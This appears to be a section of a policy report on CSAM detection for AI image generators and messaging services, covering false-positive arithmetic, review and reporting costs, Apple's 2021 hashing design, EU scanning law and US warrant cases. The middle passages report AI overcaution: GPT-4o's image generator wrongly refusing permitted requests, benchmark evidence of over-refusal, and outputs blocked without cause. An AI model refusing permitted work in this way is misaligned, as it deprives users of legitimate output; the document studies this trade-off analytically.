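By looking for provenance marks in the images they find, investigators could count at least some of those that a hosted generator made and its output check let through. OpenAI attaches metadata recording where its pictures came from, and since Images 2.5 it has also embedded SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. An image without a mark could still have come from a hosted service, because not every company adds one and metadata often disappears when people copy or share a picture.

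## Wrong flags, human review and the cost to users

A stricter output check might have stopped some of the pictures that ChatGPT and Grok let through, but it would also have withheld more harmless ones. How much those wrong flags affect users depends on how many there are and what the service does with them.

### Ten million images a day

Suppose a service generates 10 million images a day, of which 100 are banned. Its detector has a recall of 90%, so it flags 90 of the banned images and misses 10. The table compares two false positive rates, assuming a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each flag.

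| | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong flags | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 47% |
| Review time per day | 84 hours | 1.6 hours |

At the higher false-positive rate, more than 99% of flags are wrong. At a rate a hundred times lower, wrong flags still slightly outnumber right ones. For 99% of flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 11 million permitted pictures.

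With 10,000 banned pictures a day instead of 100, the higher false positive rate would also give a precision of 47%. A filter for violent pictures can therefore have much higher precision than a filter for CSAM with identical error rates, because people ask for violent pictures more often.

Most of the filters that Jin and colleagues tested on generated pictures had higher false positive rates than either rate in the example. GPT-4o's rate of 2.9% would mean 290,000 wrong flags a day here. Those filters covered many categories, and the harmless pictures in the test may have been harder to judge than ordinary ones, so a dedicated CSAM classifier should do much better.

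There is some evidence that a classifier can keep wrong flags low. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags from OpenAI's classifier, and in this example that precision would mean only 35 wrong flags for every 90 right ones. Relative improvements are less informative. OpenAI estimates that its new classifier makes 48% fewer flags with the same recall, but that reduction would raise a precision of 0.9% only to 1.7%.

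### Blocking, reviewing and reporting

If the service blocks flagged pictures but takes no other action, a user who makes ten pictures a day would lose about one harmless picture every 100 days at the higher rate, and about one every 27 years at the lower rate. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, and at that volume these rates would mean about 4 million or 40,000 wrong blocks a week. But the user can usually ask again and get a slightly different picture.

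Whether an action is worth taking depends on how the harm of a mistake compares with the benefit of being right. If a wrong action does harm w and a right one does good b, acting on a flag is worthwhile when

precision > w / (w + b)

If stopping one banned picture is worth losing 1,000 harmless ones, blocking is justified at any precision above 0.1%. If a wrong report does as much harm as a correct one does good, reporting needs a precision above 50%. Both versions of the detector easily meet the first threshold, but neither meets the second. These values are invented, and people will disagree about them, but a wrong report is far more harmful than a wrongly blocked picture. It can lead to a closed account and a police investigation, and the person may never learn what caused it.

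Automatic reporting at the higher false positive rate would also overwhelm the people who receive the reports. This one service would send about 3.65 million wrong reports a year and about 33,000 correct ones. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports from all sources in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

Human review reduces these errors, but how much depends on the detector. Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the banned pictures they see and 1% of the harmless ones. With 10,000 wrong flags a day, they would approve about 86 correct reports and 100 wrong ones. With 100 wrong flags, they would approve only one wrong report alongside the same 86 correct ones. A company can't make up for a poor detector with human review unless the reviewers almost never make mistakes. Tired reviewers who see 111 harmless pictures for each banned one will probably make more mistakes.

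An output check can correctly flag something the user never asked for, a problem that a scan of uploads does not have. In the example of the dog by the canal, the detector was right about the red bicycle, but the user had not requested one, so reporting her would be a mistake. An upload is much better evidence of what a person has or wants than a picture drawn by a model. Before treating a flagged output as evidence against the user, a reviewer needs to see the prompt, any uploaded picture and the account's other requests.

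NCMEC explains that federal law requires American companies to report suspected CSAM once they become aware of it, so a company may have little choice about whether to report. It can still state in the report whether the user requested the material or the model produced it unprompted, which may matter a great deal to the user.

### Permitted pictures that users never get

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (March 2025) measured over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the rules allow, in GPT-4o's image generator. Letting the chat model refuse requests, on top of the other safeguards, raised the score for safe outcomes from 0.969 to 0.975 but lowered the score for not refusing permitted requests from 0.899 to 0.830.

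Unsafe outcomes fell from 31 to 25 per 1,000, while wrong refusals rose from 101 to 170 per 1,000. That is a large increase in wrong refusals for a small gain in safety, at least on those test requests. Ordinary requests are probably less likely to trigger a refusal, but they far outnumber harmful ones. The added layer acts before the model draws anything, so the comparison measures the effect of stricter prompt filtering and doesn't isolate the effect of the output check.

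These scores are out of date because OpenAI has since replaced the generator and many of the safeguards. It published no corresponding score in its card for Images 2.5. Every prompt in the earlier test was an attempt to get a banned picture, so a system that refused everything would have shown no banned pictures and received a perfect score. A second set of harmless but difficult prompts would show whether the system achieved its low rate of 1.09% by also blocking permitted pictures.

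OVERT, a benchmark from 2025, is one such set and measures over-refusal in five widely used image generators. Paper Notes' *OVERT*, a summary of the work, describes a strong trade-off between safety and usefulness across the five. It also mentions reports that Google's Gemini refused to draw white people while accepting similar requests for other groups. Five generators are too few to establish that the trade-off is unavoidable. Making one detector's threshold stricter never reduces its wrong flags, but switching to a better detector can reduce them while catching more harmful pictures. In the test by Jin and colleagues, GPT-4o caught twice as many harmful pictures as Q16 and wrongly flagged fewer than half as many harmless ones.

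Evidence of wrong blocks by the output check itself is mostly anecdotal. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that the company's API keeps rejecting pictures that ChatGPT would produce. According to the error message, the block occurred at the output stage and the category was sexual content. The complaint may be justified, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell, because the service withheld the picture. Users generally can't know whether an output check was wrong because they never see the blocked picture, whereas people whose photographs a service removes know what was in them and can argue that the service made a mistake.

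### What appeals can measure

The best-known platform figure for wrong flags is 0.12%, from Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232*, a report on hash matching in unencrypted private messages on Messenger and Instagram in 2024. Meta acted on about 1.5 million pictures and videos in conversations that included at least one user in the EU. Users appealed about 76,900 of these decisions, and Meta restored about 1,800 items, or 0.12% of the 1.5 million.

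The 0.12% is a share of the items Meta acted on, not of the permitted pictures it scanned, so it is not a false positive rate. It is closer to a measure of precision, but it includes a wrong flag only if the user appealed and Meta agreed.

Users appealed only about 5% of the decisions, and 2.3% of those appeals succeeded. If the decisions that nobody appealed were wrong as often, there would have been about 35,000 errors instead of 1,800. That is probably too high, since people who know they shared illegal material have less reason to appeal. However, some innocent people will give up or miss the deadline, so the true error rate is likely to be above 0.12%. Meta also has reviewers audit a daily sample of the matches. The results of those audits would give a much better estimate, because they don't depend on who complains, but the company has not included them.

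Even 2.3% would be a good result compared with the 0.9% precision in the example, where over 99% of flags were wrong. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Meta overturned 7.47% of automated moderation decisions in the EU on both Facebook and Instagram, across all kinds of content. The two rates may be counted differently, and rules on hate speech, for example, leave much more room for disagreement than a match with a listed picture.

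Even a system with a low average error rate can seriously harm the people it wrongly flags. In August 2022 the New York Times reported on two fathers who had photographed their young sons' medical problems for doctors. Google flagged the photographs, closed the men's accounts and reported them. The police investigated and cleared both men, but Google did not restore their accounts.

The photographs were new, so they could not have been on a hash list. They also show why a classifier and a reviewer may make the same mistake. A medical photograph can contain the features that a classifier was trained to detect, and a reviewer who sees only the photograph cannot know that a doctor asked for it. The earlier calculation assumed that reviewers would reject 99% of wrong flags, but they may reject far fewer for pictures like these. Appeals could correct such mistakes if the company considered evidence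 beyond the picture, such as a message from a doctor or the result of a police investigation.

### Reports that police cannot use

Germany publishes some of the clearest figures on what happens to reports after they leave NCMEC. A chart by its Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, shows that the office received 55,635 reports in 2020 and 205,728 in 2024. Staff check whether a report describes a crime, look for a place where it could be investigated, and pass it to the police force responsible.

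In 2024 the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police office, judged 106,353 of the reports, or 52%, relevant under German criminal law (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The figure for 2023 was 89,336, or about 50% (Bundestag, 2025). So in both years about half the reports did not describe a crime in Germany.

The 48% figure shows how much checking remains after a company and NCMEC have both handled a report. It isn't the error rate of image detectors, because NCMEC's reports also concern text and other conduct, and some pictures are illegal in the United States but not in Germany. In heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the BKA's president, Holger Münch, said that the office passed cases to state authorities 16,000 times that year. Police didn't necessarily drop the other 90,000 relevant reports, because one case can include several reports.

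A correct flag can also produce a useless report. NCMEC could not determine where the offence took place in more than 10% of the reports that companies sent in 2025. It named 12 companies, including Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI, that had this problem in more than half their reports. It saw significant improvements from Amazon and xAI in early 2026.

Reports about AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Amazon accounts for most of the rise.

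| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025, at least |
|---|---|
| Material Amazon found in AI training data | 1,100,000 |
| Material other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file, no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate material from an uploaded file and a prompt | 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated material | 7,000 |
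| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |
| AI involved in some unknown way | 133,000 |

Amazon's 1.1 million reports contained nothing that investigators could act on. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying it warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a spokesperson said that its safeguards for training data could not provide as much detail as tools for consumers. Removing abuse images from training data is worthwhile, but sending a separate report for each discovery without saying where the material came from helps investigators very little.

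It also misled the public. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* blames a single "Generative AI" checkbox on NCMEC's form, which a company might tick for known pictures in training data, newly generated pictures or a text prompt alone. According to the article, Stanford researchers had predicted this confusion and also over-reporting, since the penalties for missing something are severe. In a letter to NCMEC published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the writer worried that people would wrongly conclude that Amazon's products were unusually likely to generate CSAM. OpenAI filed the second-most reports in the same period, 75,000, far fewer than Amazon.

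The smaller rows are more informative about output checks. Of the roughly 182,000 reports in which users possessed, generated or tried to generate such material, about 96% involved applying AI to an existing file. Most of these cases were probably detectable when the user uploaded the file. The totals don't show which check flagged the material, but they suggest that scanning uploads produces far more reports than scanning finished images.

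Companies could also save investigators work by labelling the pictures their own generators made. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 pictures and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked just over 11,000.

### The people who have to look

NCMEC labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025, or about 40,000 a day. Analysts record the type of content and the estimated age of the children so the police can see which reports are most urgent. At least three reviews must confirm that a picture is CSAM before its hash goes on the list that companies use.

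Automation spares analysts some repeat viewing. Once they have labelled a file, the software recognises it when another company reports it. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique. NCMEC has received pictures of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years, and without hash matching, people might have had to look at them repeatedly.

Rodriguez and colleagues add that classifiers help protect investigators from the mental health risks of seeing large amounts of traumatic material. Classifiers can do this by sorting the queue so that staff see the most serious cases first and can prepare for them. A classifier used to search for new material can increase these risks, because it finds pictures that nobody would otherwise have had to review.

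Reducing wrong flags does not reduce reviewers' exposure to banned pictures, which in the example stays at 90 a day. The worse detector mixes those 90 with 10,000 harmless pictures, while nearly half the pictures flagged by the better detector are banned. The better detector saves a lot of time and exposes fewer users' private pictures to strangers, but it makes each hour of review much more distressing. A company that halves its review staff because flags have halved may leave each remaining reviewer with twice as many disturbing pictures.

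Wrong flags mainly waste investigators' time, and Münch told heise online that BKA staff were already overwhelmed. In 2025, NCMEC identified more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. Each empty report makes these a little harder to find, so children bear part of the harm of over-reporting.

### How many wrong flags are worth accepting

The child-safety case for tolerating wrong flags starts from the harm done when a system misses an abuse image. Rodriguez and colleagues write that children are revictimised each time someone sees images of their abuse, and that it is unacceptable for any child to be missed because a system performs poorly. Generated images also have real victims. NCMEC counts more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life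 with direct access to the child. A flag on an altered photograph can therefore lead to a child who needs help now.

The Bundestag paper notes that a considerable share of solved cases in Germany already depends on reports from NCMEC. Münch said that 75% of leads result in a suspect being identified. Losing a few pictures of dogs and canals seems a minor harm compared with these results.

The opposing case is strongest when a flag has consequences beyond the lost picture. The two fathers lost their accounts and came under police investigation for following medical advice. Leu and colleagues also found in their audit that classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, so an overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. No child should be missed, but only flagging every picture can guarantee that.

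Most of this disagreement is easier to resolve if a service sets separate thresholds for blocking and reporting. A service that uses one threshold for both will either let through pictures it could have blocked with little harm to users or accuse people on too little evidence.

A block that is a minor inconvenience in one category can do harm in another. Tech Policy Press warns that overly aggressive detection of self-harm can put vulnerable young people under surveillance when they are looking for support. Someone who is refused a picture about recovering from self-harm may take the refusal as a judgement on the subject or on them. The service would need to distinguish pictures that discuss self-harm from those that encourage it, but in the UnsafeBench tests the classifiers' average F1 score for the self-harm category was below 0.5. A low threshold that makes sense for CSAM could easily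 do more harm than good in this category.

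## What scanning reveals about users

Whenever a wrongly flagged image goes to a reviewer, a stranger sees a user's harmless picture. What else users give up depends on where the detector runs, what the company keeps afterwards, and whether anyone can find out what the detector is meant to flag.

### Server, platform and device

Detection can run on the image generator's own server, on a platform to which people upload pictures, or on the user's device.

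| | Generator's server | Upload platform | User's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the picture before the check | The company that generated it | The company that stores or carries it | Only the user |
| Who may see it after a flag | Company reviewers, then NCMEC and the police | The same | Under Apple's plan, nobody until about 30 matches, then Apple's reviewers |
| What the company keeps | Whatever its terms allow, and flagged pictures for longer | The same, with a 12-month limit for flagged private messages in the EU | Under Apple's plan, an encrypted record of every uploaded photograph |
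| Who can check the hash list | The organisations that compile it | The same | The same, though Apple's users could have confirmed that everyone had the same list |

The company that generated the picture of the dog beside the canal had it before the user did, so running a detector over it doesn't give anyone new access. A private message is different because the company only carries it. If the message is end-to-end encrypted, only the sender and the recipient can read it, and the company would need a new way to inspect the picture in order to scan it. The same detector can therefore be a small intrusion at an image generator and a large one in a messaging app.

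Storing and reviewing images can still add considerably to the exposure of a generator's users. The service that made 10 million images a day wrongly flagged about 10,000 of them at the higher false positive rate. If it kept every flagged image for 30 days, it would hold about 300,000 harmless images marked as suspicious at any given time. At the lower rate, it would hold about 3,000. A more accurate detector therefore protects these users' privacy as much as a shorter storage period does.

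Companies also keep information about who made each picture. OpenAI advises developers who build on its models to associate every upload with a user and to send a stable identifier with each request. It tells them to hash email addresses or usernames first, so that OpenAI does not receive them directly. Hashing hides the address from a casual reader, but the identifier still links all of one person's requests. Anyone who has the address and knows the hashing method can compute the same identifier and find that person, unless the developer mixed in a secret value.

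Users can't inspect a hash list, and most companies that use one can't either. A classifier's training pictures are just as hard to check. A safety reasoning model could be easier to check, because a company can publish the written policy that the model applies. Outsiders would still have to trust that the company was using the published policy.

### Business customers who are promised that nothing is kept

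Some businesses send confidential material to AI models and want the provider to delete it at once. According to OpenAI's developer documentation in 2025, the company stored requests and results for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers could have this storage switched off, an arrangement called zero data retention. Even for these customers, OpenAI scanned uploaded images for CSAM and kept any suspected ones for manual review. Microsoft, which also sold access to OpenAI's models, let approved customers switch off both the storage and the human review of possible abuse, but its automatic filter kept running.

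A provider can promise to keep nothing and still check each finished picture, because software can inspect a picture in memory, release it and delete it within seconds. However, the provider cannot review past requests, so the business customer has to look for patterns of misuse itself, and it may have less experience and fewer staff than the provider.

OpenAI also advises developers to keep records of any incident they report, including data that could help identify the person responsible. In the United States, a company that reports suspected CSAM to NCMEC must preserve the contents of the report for a year after reporting it. European rules for private messages set a maximum of one year, counted from when the company identifies the material. If both rules applied to a message containing a picture identified on 1 March and reported on 5 March, the company would have to delete the picture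 by 1 March of the next year under the European rule but keep it until 5 March under the American one.

### Apple's 2021 design

Apple tried to find pictures on a list among its users' photographs without learning anything about the rest. The plan covered only photographs being uploaded to iCloud Photos, the company's online storage. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel outline how it combined NeuralHash with encryption, and Apple's 2021 technical papers describe the steps.

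Apple would have scrambled the hash list with a secret that only its servers held, then put the scrambled list on every phone, where the owner could not read the entries. Before uploading a photograph, the phone would compute its NeuralHash and use the hash to lock a small package, which Apple called a safety voucher. The voucher would contain a low-resolution copy of the photograph, and the phone would upload the voucher with the original.

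The voucher had two layers of encryption, and Apple's server could decrypt the outer one only if the photograph's hash matched an entry on the list. The phone never received the result, so its owner could not use the phone to test which pictures were listed.

The phone had divided the key to the inner lock among the vouchers, using a method called threshold secret sharing. Suppose the threshold is two, the key is 7, and the phone picks the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses x = 0 at the key. The first matching voucher contains the point (1, 10) and the second contains (2, 13). A line through the first point could cross x = 0 at any value, so someone with only that point learns nothing about the key. Only one line passes through both points, and it crosses x = 0 at 7. For a threshold of 30, the phone uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine, and 29 points still reveal nothing about the key.

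A person with 10,000 photographs would have uploaded 10,000 vouchers, and if 29 of them matched, Apple could not have viewed the low-resolution copy in any of them. The phone would also have produced some decoy vouchers that looked like matches, so that Apple could not count the real ones below the threshold. At 30 real matches, the server could have opened only the matching vouchers. Apple's staff would have looked at the copies after the second hash had rejected forged collisions. If they confirmed CSAM, Apple would have closed the account and reported it to NCMEC.

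In one respect this was more private than what other companies were already doing. Apple held the keys to its users' ordinary iCloud photographs at the time, so it could have scanned them all on its servers, and the vouchers added very little to what it could already see. The privacy advantage would have been much greater if Apple had later encrypted the photographs so that it could not read them, as many people suspected it planned to do.

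### Objections and withdrawal

The main objection to Apple's design was that it put a scanner on people's own devices, and that only Apple's policy limited it to CSAM and to photographs bound for iCloud. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel warn that such a system could be extended to detect other crimes or political dissent, or to identify whistleblowers and journalists. Once Apple has scrambled the list of hashes, the hash of a protest poster looks like any other entry.

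Apple replied that it would refuse any government's demand to add other material. It planned to require every entry to come from organisations under two governments, and to publish a fingerprint of the scrambled list so that users could confirm they all had the same one. These safeguards would have guarded against a secret list for one person or an addition by a single organisation. They would have been weaker against a law requiring Apple to search for something else, and users who confirmed the fingerprint still would not have known what was on the list.

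Scanning on a device also lets attackers study the software in private. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel argue that the risk of abuse would still make client-side scanning "highly problematic" even if the hash were accurate and reliable.

Child-protection groups saw the plan very differently, and NCMEC's president publicly welcomed it. Apple reported far fewer cases than other large companies, with 267 in 2023 compared with about 1.5 million from Google. Report counts are a poor measure of abuse, but the amount of abuse on the two services is unlikely to have differed by that much. For victims, every copy still in circulation is also a breach of privacy that they never had a chance to refuse.

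Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, when it introduced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos. In 2023 it told the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group campaigning for the plan's return, that scanning private storage could create new openings for data thieves and lead to demands for wider searches. A woman whose images had circulated sued the company in December 2024 for abandoning the plan.

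Except for the objection about expansion, none of this counts against checking the output of a hosted generator. The company runs the detector on its own computers and already has the picture, so it doesn't need vouchers. But it can change what the check blocks overnight, and users would learn of it only if the company told them or they noticed new refusals.

### What a hash gives away

A perceptual hash reveals some information about the picture, although people sometimes describe it as a fingerprint that reveals nothing. Anyone who knows the method can tell from the eight-bit code for the photograph of the lake, 1110 0010, that the top of the picture is bright except on the right and that most of the bottom is dark. They cannot tell whether the picture shows a lake or something with a similar pattern of light and dark, such as a white sheet over a lawn.

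A hash's length limits how much it can reveal about a picture. A PhotoDNA hash takes up 144 bytes, the same as a greyscale thumbnail of 12 by 12 pixels. A PDQ hash is only as large as 32 such pixels, and a NeuralHash only as large as 12. A hash may contain far less information about the picture than a thumbnail of the same size.

Madden and colleagues tested whether software could reconstruct pictures from the hashes of all three designs. Microsoft had said this was impossible with PhotoDNA, and a blog post had challenged the claim. The reconstruction failed for every design on a varied collection of everyday pictures. It partly succeeded on handwritten digits and celebrity portraits, but only with PhotoDNA, and the reconstructed portraits were too poor to recognise the person.

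This is because portraits all have much the same layout, as do images of digits. A model trained on thousands of portraits can produce a plausible face from very little information, and most of that face comes from its training. A plausible face in the reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the hash reveals the person's identity.

Madden and colleagues conclude that hashes protect privacy sufficiently, but their results don't fully support this. One method failed on one varied collection, and a better method might reveal more. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider the earlier work on PhotoDNA a successful partial inversion and a challenge to the 2008 requirement that the software not share identifiable content. Both groups accept that PhotoDNA hashes reveal some information, but they disagree about whether it is enough to matter.

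Researchers have also tried to identify the kind of object in a picture from its hash alone, which takes less information than reconstructing the picture. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite a study of NeuralHash that succeeded up to 52% of the time in some categories. Madden and colleagues cite another that found PhotoDNA resistant to this kind of attack. This is surprising because NeuralHash has the shorter code, but the studies used different tests. NeuralHash also comes from a neural network trained on what pictures look like to people, so its short hash may contain more information about the subject.

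The simplest way to learn about a user from their hashes is to hash a copy of a particular picture and look for a match, which shows whether the user has it without any reconstruction. Hash lists are made for this check, and it works just as well for a leaflet or a leaked document. A company that deletes its users' pictures but keeps the hashes can still check whether a user had any picture it is given.

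Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that a longer hash can reduce collisions but also reveals more about the picture. Current designs are far from the point where this trade-off becomes unavoidable. An ideal hash that accepted only exact matches would need about 56 bits to limit false matches to one picture in 50 billion against a list of a million. NeuralHash already has 96 bits and PhotoDNA has 1,152, so a better design could have fewer collisions without being any longer. It is an open problem how much tolerance for small changes such a design could keep.

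### Scanning private messages in Europe

A 2002 European Union directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. Since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps and webmail, so companies have needed an exemption to scan private messages for CSAM. The first exemption expired on 3 April 2026, after the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, failed to agree on an extension. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue their voluntary measures, according to apd.cat's *100% of providers lose legal protection to scan messages* (2026).

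The current exemption, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), permits scanning but does not require it. It applies until 3 April 2028. The Council approved it on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining (Council of the EU, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

Companies that use the exemption must choose the least intrusive technology available and assess its effect on privacy beforehand. They must tell users about the scanning and give them a way to complain. A person must confirm any newly found material before the company reports it. This rule doesn't apply to pictures that match a hash list, so a company may report a match that none of its employees has looked at. Companies may store flagged messages only as long as strictly necessary, and never for more than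 12 months.

The regulation also requires companies to keep errors as low as possible, but sets no numerical limit. Companies must publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology every year, with the first reports due in early 2027. The reports could show how often hash matching wrongly flags pictures in real traffic, if the European Commission's standard form makes companies state whether a rate is per picture, per flag or per comparison. The regulation describes a hash as "non-reconvertible", a stronger claim than the research on PhotoDNA supports.

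The exemption does not cover any message to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be applied" appear to rule out scanning a picture on the phone just before the app encrypts it. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) names WhatsApp and Signal among the apps that remain outside the scanning regime. France consented to the text but objected that the wording on encryption was very broad.

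An image generator probably needs no exemption, because a person who asks a model for a picture is not communicating with another person. The EU's general data protection law still applies to the pictures and the user's account. A generator built into a messaging app could be a harder case, particularly if the app scanned the picture again when the user sent it to a friend.

### The case for scanning and the case against

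Supporters of scanning argue that investigators depend on it. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that Catherine De Bolle, the head of the EU's police agency Europol, expressed grave concern about the lapse in April. In *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, the EPP Group, the largest in the Parliament, calls the lapse an unprecedented "blind spot" and says the law barred platforms from flagging CSAM. If the big companies kept scanning anyway, the blind spot was smaller than the group suggests.

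An earlier gap gives better evidence. When messaging services first came under the directive in December 2020, Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU, and NCMEC counted 58% fewer reports concerning the EU over the next 18 weeks. Scanning clearly produces a large share of the reports. It is less certain how many children it protects, since German police find that about half the reports they receive do not describe a crime under German law. But the other half is still a very large number of reports, and each may concern a child nobody else has noticed.

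Privacy researchers object to inspecting everyone's messages to find a few offenders. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed an open letter urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, campaigns against the plans. The German Bar Association argues that searching everyone is still unlawful when companies do it voluntarily. It would allow scanning only of particular suspects, on a judge's order, and only for known material.

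Confidential messages protect children too. According to the regulation, victims rely on them to speak to a trusted adult, a support organisation or a lawyer. A teenager who fears that a company might read her message may never send it, and this will not appear in any report.

Better figures would narrow the disagreement but not end it. Member states will have to publish how many children they identified and how many offenders they convicted through reports of this kind. But nobody can tell from a count of identified children how many the police would have found in some other way. People who think searching without suspicion is wrong in principle will not change their minds because it works, and their position will be hard to accept for anyone who has seen such a search lead to a child's rescue.

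### The permanent regulation

The Commission proposed a permanent law in 2022, and negotiators had still not agreed on it in early December 2026. The Council settled its position in November 2025. That position would make voluntary scanning permanent and set up an EU Centre on Child Sexual Abuse to process companies' reports and maintain a database of indicators, according to Digital Watch's *EU moves forward on new online child protection rules*. A public body would then be responsible for the list of material that detectors look for, which might make it easier to audit. Euronews (2025) reported that technology companies broadly welcomed the compromise, though one industry group insisted that the final law protect encryption.

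The Parliament wants to replace voluntary scanning with compulsory orders against suspects. It insists that a judge approve them (Rudl, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026). A sixth round of talks ended on 29 September without a deal on private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026).

The talks were due to finish on 8 December, but *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) described an agreement by then as far from certain. A leaked proposal from Ireland, which chaired the Council, would remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could lead to client-side scanning. Companies would not have to adopt it, but the law would no longer clearly prohibit a design like Apple's in a messaging app.

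### When American police may open a matched file

U.S. federal law requires companies to report CSAM they become aware of, but not to search for it. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before searching someone's private files, but it doesn't bind a company that searches on its own initiative. If the law ordered companies to scan, a court might treat them as agents of the government, and defendants could try to have the evidence thrown out.

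Police may usually repeat a search that a private company has already made, as long as they go no further. This rule is hard to apply to a hash match, because the company's software has matched the file to a known picture but its employees may not have opened it. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether an officer who opens the file goes further than the company did.

| Case | Court | Did police need a warrant to open the matched file? |
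|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Reddick* (2018) | Fifth Circuit | No |
| *United States v. Miller* (2020) | Sixth Circuit | No |
| *United States v. Wilson* (2021) | Ninth Circuit | Yes |
| *United States v. Maher* (2024) | Second Circuit | Yes, but the evidence stood because the police had acted in good faith |

In *Miller*, the court reasoned that the match made it virtually certain that the file showed what a Google employee had seen when adding the original to the list, so opening it would only confirm that. In *Wilson*, the court reasoned that by opening the images, the officer learned exactly what they showed, which he could not have learned from the label in Google's report. An earlier case, *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), treated NCMEC as part of the government for this purpose, so the same limits can apply to its analysts.

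The reasoning in *Miller* depends on how reliable the match is. Virtual certainty is a fair description of an exact-duplicate match but may not be of a perceptual hash match, and courts have had little public evidence on how often perceptual matches are wrong. Until the Supreme Court settles the question, the answer will also depend on which court hears the case.

Getting a warrant takes time, which can matter when a child is in danger, although police can often act without one in an emergency. Requiring a warrant also means that a judge considers the evidence before an officer looks at someone's private pictures. The requirement seldom makes an investigation impossible, because police can usually apply for a warrant using the match as evidence.

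The argument from *Miller* would be much weaker for a newly generated picture, because nobody has seen an earlier copy and a classifier or a safety reasoning model will normally have flagged it. Police can generally look at the picture without a warrant if a company's reviewer opened it before reporting it, but they would be wise to get one if nobody at the company has opened it.
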